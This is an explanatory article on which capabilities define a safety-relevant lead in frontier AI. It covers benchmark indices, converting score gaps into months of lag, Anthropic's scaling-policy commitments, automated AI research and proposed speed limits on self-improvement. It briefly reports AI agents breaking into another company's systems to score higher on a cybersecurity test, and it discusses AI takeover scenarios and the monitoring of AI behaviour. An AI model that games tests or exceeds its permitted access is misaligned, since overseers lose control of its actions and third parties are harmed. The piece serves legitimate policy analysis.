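# Which capabilities define a safety-relevant lead in frontier AI

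## What a capability lead is and how it could buy safety

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. A developer's *capability lead* over a rival is the time the rival would need to reach the developer's current level. The same gap is the rival's *lag*.

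People who worry about the dangers of AI care about capability leads because a developer that is ahead has time to make its systems safer. It can hold a model back, or delay training the next one, without losing first place to a less careful company. How long it can wait depends on which capabilities it leads in. Models write software, look for security holes, prove theorems and answer questions about biology, and a company may be well ahead at one of these and level with its rivals at another. A *safety-relevant lead* is a lead in the capabilities that determine how long a developer can spend on safety without losing first place. People disagree about which capabilities those are.

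### From test scores to months

Comparisons between models usually start from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index of *general performance*, meaning how well a model does across many kinds of task. Scores show which model is ahead, but the length of its lead in time also depends on how fast the model behind is improving. A rival that trails by G points and gains r points a month needs G/r months to reach the leader's present level. A gap of 8 points is therefore a two-month lead over a rival that gains four points a month, and an eight-month lead over one that gains one point a month.

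The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch has used it to compare closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an interface the developer controls, with *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2025, Epoch put the best open-weight models about 7 points behind the frontier, a lag of three months. For the first five months of 2026, it found a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. It compared those 8 points to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although these two models came out more than eight months apart. The gap in points between the same two models can also change as the index is updated. The October study compared its 7 points to the gap between GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, but in the data behind the 2026 study those models are less than 3 points apart, presumably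 because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in.

Epoch calculates the lag in months separately. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test this, it resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts the open model as level if it beats the older one in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, and the same data give a lag of six months instead of four if the open model must have the higher score outright.

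Another method uses individual benchmarks instead of an index. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on January 20, 2025, 4.3 months later. The post found that open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on benchmarks with private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open models train towards the public tests, or fail to filter the questions out of their training data, which makes the lead look shorter on public benchmarks than it is.

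The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses another scale, on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher has a 75% chance. The scale doesn't measure time, so CAISI too had to plot scores against release dates to express the gap in months. On that basis, CAISI judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

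All these figures measure past gaps, meaning the age of the leader's old model when the rival matched it. A developer deciding how long it can wait needs to know its current lead, which is the time until the rival matches its newest model, and nobody can observe that until it happens. The past gap equals the current lead only if the rival keeps closing gaps at the same speed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it measured hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. But two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

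A common measure of capability is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If one model has a two-hour horizon and another has a one-hour horizon, the first model's lead is the number of months the second's developer needs to double its horizon, not the one-hour difference. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post cites a measurement of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that gave 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

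### Spending a lead

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if the United States and other democracies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they may be able to "spend" part of it on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before anyone builds something stronger. He thought that a lead of one or two years could decide whether reliable tools for inspecting models exist when they are needed. If the United States and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, he argued, any slowdown would be "essentially impossible".

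Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and its closest rival, which is less careful, will match it in July. The developer has a six-month lead, so it stops training stronger models and works on safeguards. If the safeguards take four months, it can resume training in May with two months of its lead left. If they take eight months, the rival catches up before they are finished, and the developer must either resume training with weak safeguards or let the rival overtake it. In the usual version of the idea, it resumes training, because a pause that puts the less careful company ahead may leave everyone worse off.

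The effect of a delay depends on whether the developer delays training or only release. If it delays training, its lead shrinks month by month. If it delays only release and keeps training privately, it keeps its capability lead but gives up revenue, and its staff work with increasingly strong models behind safeguards designed for weaker ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused in response to an accident, whereas using a lead for safety means deciding to stop before one happens.

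*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed plan for when to stop. The plan assumes a responsible company that is 1–12 months ahead of its competitors. By default, the company pauses when its AI systems are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, because stronger systems get more safety work done in each month of the pause. The company uses most of its lead for the pause but not all of it, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed carefully once they take over the development of further AI.

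The plan also allows for exceptions. A company with a large lead can pause earlier and still have time left for the main pause. If a rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the leader can slow down without losing much of its lead, because the rival slows down too. Even with these exceptions, an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome according to the plan itself, because a year or less is too short for the work.

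The plan considers having the leader stop for good instead of racing to resume. The leader would let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever is then in front. This would also show governments that the company is serious about its warnings. But the new leader might ignore the results, and the plan expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree to this approach.

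It also matters who holds the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12–24 months over Chinese developers, and that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic would gain commercially from such controls, but that has no bearing on whether a close race creates this pressure. A single company cannot use this national lead on its own. If another American developer is two months behind, the company has only two months unless the domestic rivals slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes the same problem. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

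Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company in front can pull others towards better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that gains a six-month lead by speeding up the whole field may have less time in total than if it had held back.

### What the time is for

A developer can use a lead most directly to build safeguards for its own model. Most large developers have a policy that sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on access and tighter security. Another of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

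Until February 2026, Anthropic also said that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. It dropped that commitment, saying that it would fall behind less responsible companies. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now adopts stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. They accept that the competitive problem is real, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

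A developer using its lead this way has until a rival can take over its customers and its influence on the industry, which suggests comparing the two on general performance. But where AI systems do much of the research, a rival's current score may be less informative than how fast its systems can build their successors. This suggests comparing the two on *automated AI research*, meaning AI systems doing the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI.

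A lead also gives a developer early use of the strongest model for safety research, including as a subject of study. Current models show the behaviour that researchers want to understand, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He concedes that the objection that nobody could say what the extra time was for had force in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little.

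The model can also do part of the research itself, but its overall score may be a poor guide to how well it does this. The roadmap distillation raises the possibility that safety depends on conceptual work whose results are hard to check, and that AI systems are comparatively bad at such work. If so, they could speed up ordinary AI research enormously before they were any good at making AI safe. A developer that had paused to work on safety could then be far ahead in AI research and still lack the model it needs, one that is good at safety work.

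People outside the company can also use the time to prepare before others have the same ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners first access to Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

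AISI calls such an interval "preparation time" for defenders, and it can be short. By October 2026, open-weight models were 6–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same month, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, had produced working attacks on Firefox from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The rival that matters to a defender is the first developer to offer the dangerous ability without safeguards, even if it is far behind in everything else. A gap in general performance does not show when that will happen, so the ability has to be measured separately.

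### Four positions

These different uses underlie four positions on how to measure a lead. The first is to measure general performance, so that a developer is ahead by as many months as its overall score is. The second is to give first priority to automated AI research. The third is to measure a separate lead for each *dangerous capability*, an ability that could directly enable catastrophic harm, such as offensive cyber skill or help with biological weapons. The fourth is to measure how far ahead a developer is in getting useful safety research out of its models.

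## The case for counting general performance

Evaluators can only test abilities that somebody has thought of. They test hacking and biology because people already fear them, but a catastrophe could come from an ability that nobody tests, such as manipulating officials. A developer that tracked its lead only in the tested dangers would then not notice a rival catching up in the one that mattered. A general score covers untested abilities indirectly, provided that abilities tend to rise together, because a model that scores higher will probably also do better at tasks outside the tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares its index to an IQ test, which measures a broad ability that is useful for many tasks.

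Developers mostly train one large model and sell it for programming, research and office work, so a better training method or a bigger training run usually improves many skills at once. A rival that copies the method gets most of the same improvements. If leads in different domains mostly have the same cause, measuring each lead separately adds work and noise but little information.

Broad scores are also harder to distort, because a developer can more easily train towards one well-known test, or publish only its good results, than do the same across dozens of tests chosen by others. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on tests that CAISI had committed to in advance. Epoch AI takes some scores from developers' own reports, which may leave out bad results, but it reduces this bias by running benchmarks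 itself and adding results from independent leaderboards. Developers can still train towards the tests, and Epoch cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

A general score could even reveal a lead in automated AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, shows how to use such scores to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Some researchers expect such an acceleration once AI systems do much of the work of building AI. If automated research sped up one developer's progress, that developer's general score would start to climb faster than its rivals' once it released the resulting models. Outsiders could see this without knowing how the company does its research.

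### Making one score from many tests

Averaging percentages across tests fails when models have taken different tests, because a model that gets 60% on a hard test may be better than one that gets 90% on an easy test. Psychologists had the same problem with exams and developed *item response theory*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that this theory separates true ability from the difficulty of the test. Each test-taker is assigned an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale.

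CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, a 75% chance is odds of 3, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. In these terms the odds are simply e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the scale before publishing it. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), 400 points mean ten times the odds, which gives

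odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

This is the same scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds, because the square root of ten is about 3.2.

As an example, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro a score of 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any task:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
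|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 97% | 32 | 457 | 99.8% |

The same gap in ability produces a difference of 51 percentage points on the hard task and fewer than three on the easy one. Two developers can therefore get similar scores on an old test that their models have nearly mastered, even when one developer is far ahead.

The software estimates abilities and difficulties from the test results alone, by finding the combination that makes those results most likely. Suppose models A and B score 75% and 50% on one test, B and C score 50% and 25% on another, and the tasks within each test are equally hard. A's odds of solving a task are then three times B's, and B's are three times C's. Each threefold difference in odds is worth 191 points on CAISI's scale, so A is 382 points ahead of C, although they never took the same test. Epoch AI describes this as stitching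 benchmarks together and compares the results to chess ratings.

The formula also predicts that A would score 75% on the second test, which it has never taken. This is a mathematical version of the argument about untested abilities, and it has the same weakness, because the prediction holds only if one underlying ability explains the results on both tests. If the first test is algebra and the second is hacking, A might do much worse than 75%.

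CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. The only benchmark in a domain therefore counts for a fifth of the total, while each benchmark in a domain with three counts for a fifteenth.

### How the Epoch index differs

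The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, one of the developers the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

Epoch works with a model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI works with individual tasks. Epoch also adds a third quantity, the benchmark's slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

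expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points. A gap on the Epoch index therefore has no fixed meaning in odds. An 8-point lead multiplies the odds by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

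The calculation does not use release dates, computing power or the identity of the developer. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores close to 0% or 100% reveal little about how good a model is. The calculation produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval.

The scale has no natural zero, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, an 8-point lead would mean a time horizon about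 three times as long.

Anthropic has made its own version for internal use. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Private benchmarks are harder to train towards. But few models have scores on both the private and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

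### Turning a score gap into months

To turn points into months, one needs to know how fast scores rise. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Dividing each developer's gap by 14 points a year gives the following lags for September 1, 2026:

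| Developer | Best model (2026 release) | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 23) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 16) | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 13) | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
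| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2) | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August 12) | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, new version (August 13) | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August 5) | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to rank, since their intervals almost coincide. Google's lag partly reflects which models it chose to release. Epoch's data contain no new model from Google's larger Pro line after February, and its Flash models are smaller and cheaper.

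Release dates provide a check on these figures. The first model to score higher than Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026, 4.4 months before Kimi K3. This agrees with the table, but the margin of error is large. If Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the first better model would be GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and the lag would be seven months. If it were at the top, the lag would be less than three months.

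Small differences in score can change the measured length of a lead even more. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it in less than three months. But no rival scored higher than o3 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro, seven months after o3's release. OpenAI's lead was therefore about three months if Grok 4 counts as having caught up and seven months if it doesn't, even though the gap between the two models' scores is far smaller than the margin of error. This is why Epoch uses a statistical test when it measures the lag of open-weight models.

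Another approach is to count how long a model stays in first place. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. But OpenAI's models often replaced each other at the top. Four of them held first place in turn from April 16 to November 18, 2025, which kept the company in the lead for seven months. The seven-week figure is therefore too pessimistic for a developer deciding whether to pause, because it counts the developer's own next model as a rival.

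The top scores have risen since September. Lee reports 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of less than two months. By mid-November the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. Epoch's September trend line had projected 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so 173 was high but within the expected range.

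A general lead can also disappear quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on the index when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and 61st a year later.

### General performance in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses a comparison with the most advanced models to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

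The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name an index. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Training compute is a rough substitute for general performance. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train the original V4 Pro, just under the line. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, nearly seven times as many. V4 Pro, which came out eight months later, has almost the same score on the index. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, so fewer of the models at that level cross the fixed line.

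The definition has the opposite problem, because its standard rises as the best models improve. A new model that only equals last year's best doesn't meet it, even if last year's best was already dangerous. A rising standard makes sense for deciding who is in the lead, but a rival can do harm as soon as it reaches a dangerous level, no matter how far ahead the leader is by then.

### Whether the tests reflect the danger

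The main objection to a general score is that its makers can include only tests that exist, and those tests don't represent the dangers in proportion. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, but danger isn't one of its criteria. CAISI's five domains include cyber but not help with biological weapons. A model could therefore become much better at designing a pathogen, and at nothing else, while its score on either scale hardly changed.

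Epoch estimates how noisy each benchmark is and how steeply its scores rise with general capability. If a dangerous skill varied independently of the others, scores on a test of it would seem noisy or rise little with general capability, so the test would have little influence on the index. The method therefore gives a skill the least weight when a general score is a poor guide to it.

Epoch itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Suppose a rival is 400 points ahead of the leader in cyber on CAISI's scale and 100 points behind in each of the other four domains. With equal weights, the two are roughly level overall, although the rival has ten times the leader's odds of success on hacking tasks. A leader that looked only at the total would think it had no lead to use up, but would not see that it was well behind in cyber.

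Even among ordinary tests, the selection can determine which model is ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes an index in which it sets the weight of each test by hand, giving 15% of the total, for example, to a test of factual knowledge that also penalises made-up answers. In the September 4, 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, the reverse of their order on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis then replaced one test with a newer edition and added another, and the two models tied at 53. A lead of one or two months on such an index may come entirely from the choice of tests.

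A high score also does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Supporters of a general score can reply that the same method can score each domain separately, so nobody has to choose between an overall score and domain scores. Epoch now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. For example, GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering while leading overall. With domain scores, the developer in the example with the 400-point gap would see its weakness immediately.

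But separate scores for each domain depend on fewer tests, so they are less certain. UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. Separate scores also don't help with dangers that nobody has learned to measure.

Another option is to choose the tests by importance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe an index of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including cybersecurity, biology, AI self-improvement and alignment. They chose the domains where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, so the list also includes chip design and financial trading. A safety version could drop those two and give more weight to the rest. Its makers would then have to decide how to weigh a month's lead in biology against a month's lead in cybersecurity,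 and a single total would still hide a rival's lead in only one domain. The general score is most useful for dangers that nobody has listed, because they have no separate measurement.

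## The case for counting automated AI research first

A general score shows how good a developer's models are now, but not how fast the developer can make better ones. Some people think this speed matters more, because a developer whose AI systems are good at AI research can use them to develop other capabilities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six tasks that could give an AI system great power if it far surpassed people at them: hacking, manipulating people, planning strategy, inventing technology, earning money, and amplifying intelligence, which includes designing better AI. He called extreme ability at any of these a "superpower".

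Intelligence amplification stands out among Bostrom's six superpowers because an AI system can use it to acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself repeatedly, and gains the remaining superpowers along the way. A system that excelled only at hacking would have no such direct path, though Bostrom allowed for indirect ones. For example, a system that excelled at strategy might get people to make it more intelligent.

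Bostrom was describing an AI system that overtakes humanity, but similar reasoning applies to companies competing with each other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also treats fast automated research in energy, robotics and weapons as dangerous. Anthropic tests for AI research first, partly because AI research alone could speed up AI so much that all the other threats in the policy would develop very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of automating AI research *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

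A general score may also reveal a lead in AI research too late, because the research behind a stronger model is finished by the time the model reaches the benchmarks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and finds that even Anthropic has had this problem with its own models. On October 26, 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Outsiders, who see only the released models, would presumably notice even later.

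### How a difference in speed becomes a lead

Two hypothetical developers have equally good models on January 1. One uses AI in its research so well that it progresses at 1.5 times the normal rate, while the other progresses at 1.1 times. After 12 months, the faster developer has made 18 months of normal progress and the slower one 13.2, a gap of 4.8 months. The slower developer needs about 4.4 more months at its own speed to reach the faster one's level at 12 months, so that is the faster one's lead. A general index would have shown no lead on January 1.

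With fixed speeds, the lead grows by the same amount every month, but it grows faster if better models also speed up the research. Suppose that in the second year the faster developer's new models raise its speed to 2, while the slower developer reaches 1.2. The gap grows by another 9.6 months of normal progress, to 14.4, and the slower developer now needs a year to reach the faster developer's current position.

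The difference in speed also matters after a pause. If the faster developer stops for 4.4 months at the end of the first year, its rival catches up. Whether the developer can pull ahead again depends on why it was faster. If it had better models, the rival now has equally good ones and may be just as fast. If it had some other advantage, such as better tools for managing thousands of AI agents, it can rebuild its lead after every pause. The two companies in the example started with equally good models, so their difference in speed must have come from something a general score did not measure.

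The lead could stay small if the slower developer copies its rival's discoveries, or if further improvements become harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a developer that speeds up also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so its AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra still expects the acceleration to compound by default. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found no bottleneck that would stop its pace from rising further.

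### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

Anthropic has built this view of leads into a public commitment. Appendix A of its policy applies when the company has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in that case until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. These terms come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

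Section 3.6 of the policy defines a highly capable model solely as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic alone had a model that could help design new biological weapons, it would have to adopt the safeguards attached to its separate biological threshold, but the promise to delay would not apply. Under this definition, a rival would not end Anthropic's lead by overtaking it in hacking or on a general index.

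The promise also applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. If it is unsure how close they are, it has no duty to delay. Its closest rivals keep their newest models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies and will have to use its judgement. It doesn't say how many months "soon" means or how long a "significant" lead is.

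Anthropic separately promises to match its rivals' protection, and to delay until it can, if every rival that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risks. Neither promise covers a careless rival close behind, which is the situation that makes people worry about races. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Some of Anthropic's plans for the threshold don't depend on what its rivals do. It intends to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security. Besides preventing misuse, security helps a developer keep its lead, because a thief who copied a model that automates AI research would gain much of its owner's research speed. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold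 be able to protect its models even from the most powerful states, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

### What counts as automated research

Anthropic's models can cross the threshold in either of two ways. They cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that two conditions hold. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

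In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in a normal year might use three times as much computing power and make its methods three times as efficient. Together these changes have the same effect as using nine times as much computing power with the old methods, which Anthropic calls a 9× "effective scaleup". A developer that doubles its pace makes two such years of progress in one, an effective scaleup of something like 81× (9 × 9).

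AI would have to do far more than double the researchers' speed to achieve this. If computing power still triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three years' worth of improvements in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps them only up to a point. Cotra assumes for simplicity that their labour and the computing power for experiments are equally important. In that case, methods improve at a pace proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed, and tripling the pace takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Combining this assumption with Anthropic's numbers gives the following results:

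| Researchers' speed | Yearly gain from better methods | Effective scale-up in a year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 1.4 times normal | 3.7× | 11× | 1.1 |
| 2 times normal | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| 4 times normal | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 9 times normal | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On these assumptions, researchers at the faster developer in the invented example work four times as fast as normal, and those at the slower one work 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the researchers' speed raises the overall pace by only about a fifth. Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, when the easy improvements are gone.

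Anthropic has had to reword its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.

Under the July revision, progress does not meet the threshold if AI is only offsetting a slowdown. Suppose improvements are becoming harder to find, and AI keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. To meet the threshold, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start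 of dramatic self-improvement, and progress may well continue at the same pace if AI is only making up for a slowdown.

This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it can miss a large lead. Suppose Anthropic kept up its old pace with the help of AI while a rival without it slowed to half speed. After a year the rival would be six months of normal progress behind, and at its own speed it would need another year to make up that gap. But Anthropic's pace would not have doubled, so the promise to delay would not apply unless its models could replace its research staff.

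### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, regardless of who is ahead. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A developer loses less of its lead through this kind of wait than through a full pause, because it can continue research with its older models. Suppose a new model would raise the faster developer's speed from 1.5 to 2. If the developer waits three months before using the model for research, it loses 1.5 months of normal progress, compared with six months if it stops all research for that time. A law that bound all the leading developers would also slow the others, so none would have to fall behind another to comply, though they could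 lose ground to rivals the law doesn't reach.

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. It has promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In the example, that would set the developer back about a week of normal progress. Anthropic can still use the model for safety research immediately. Parekh reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

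The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, and he calls even that optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. He has said that the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

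A waiting period is simpler to apply than Anthropic's threshold, since nobody has to work out how much of the company's progress is due to AI. Someone still has to decide which models are strong enough for the wait to apply.

### Deciding when a developer has crossed the threshold

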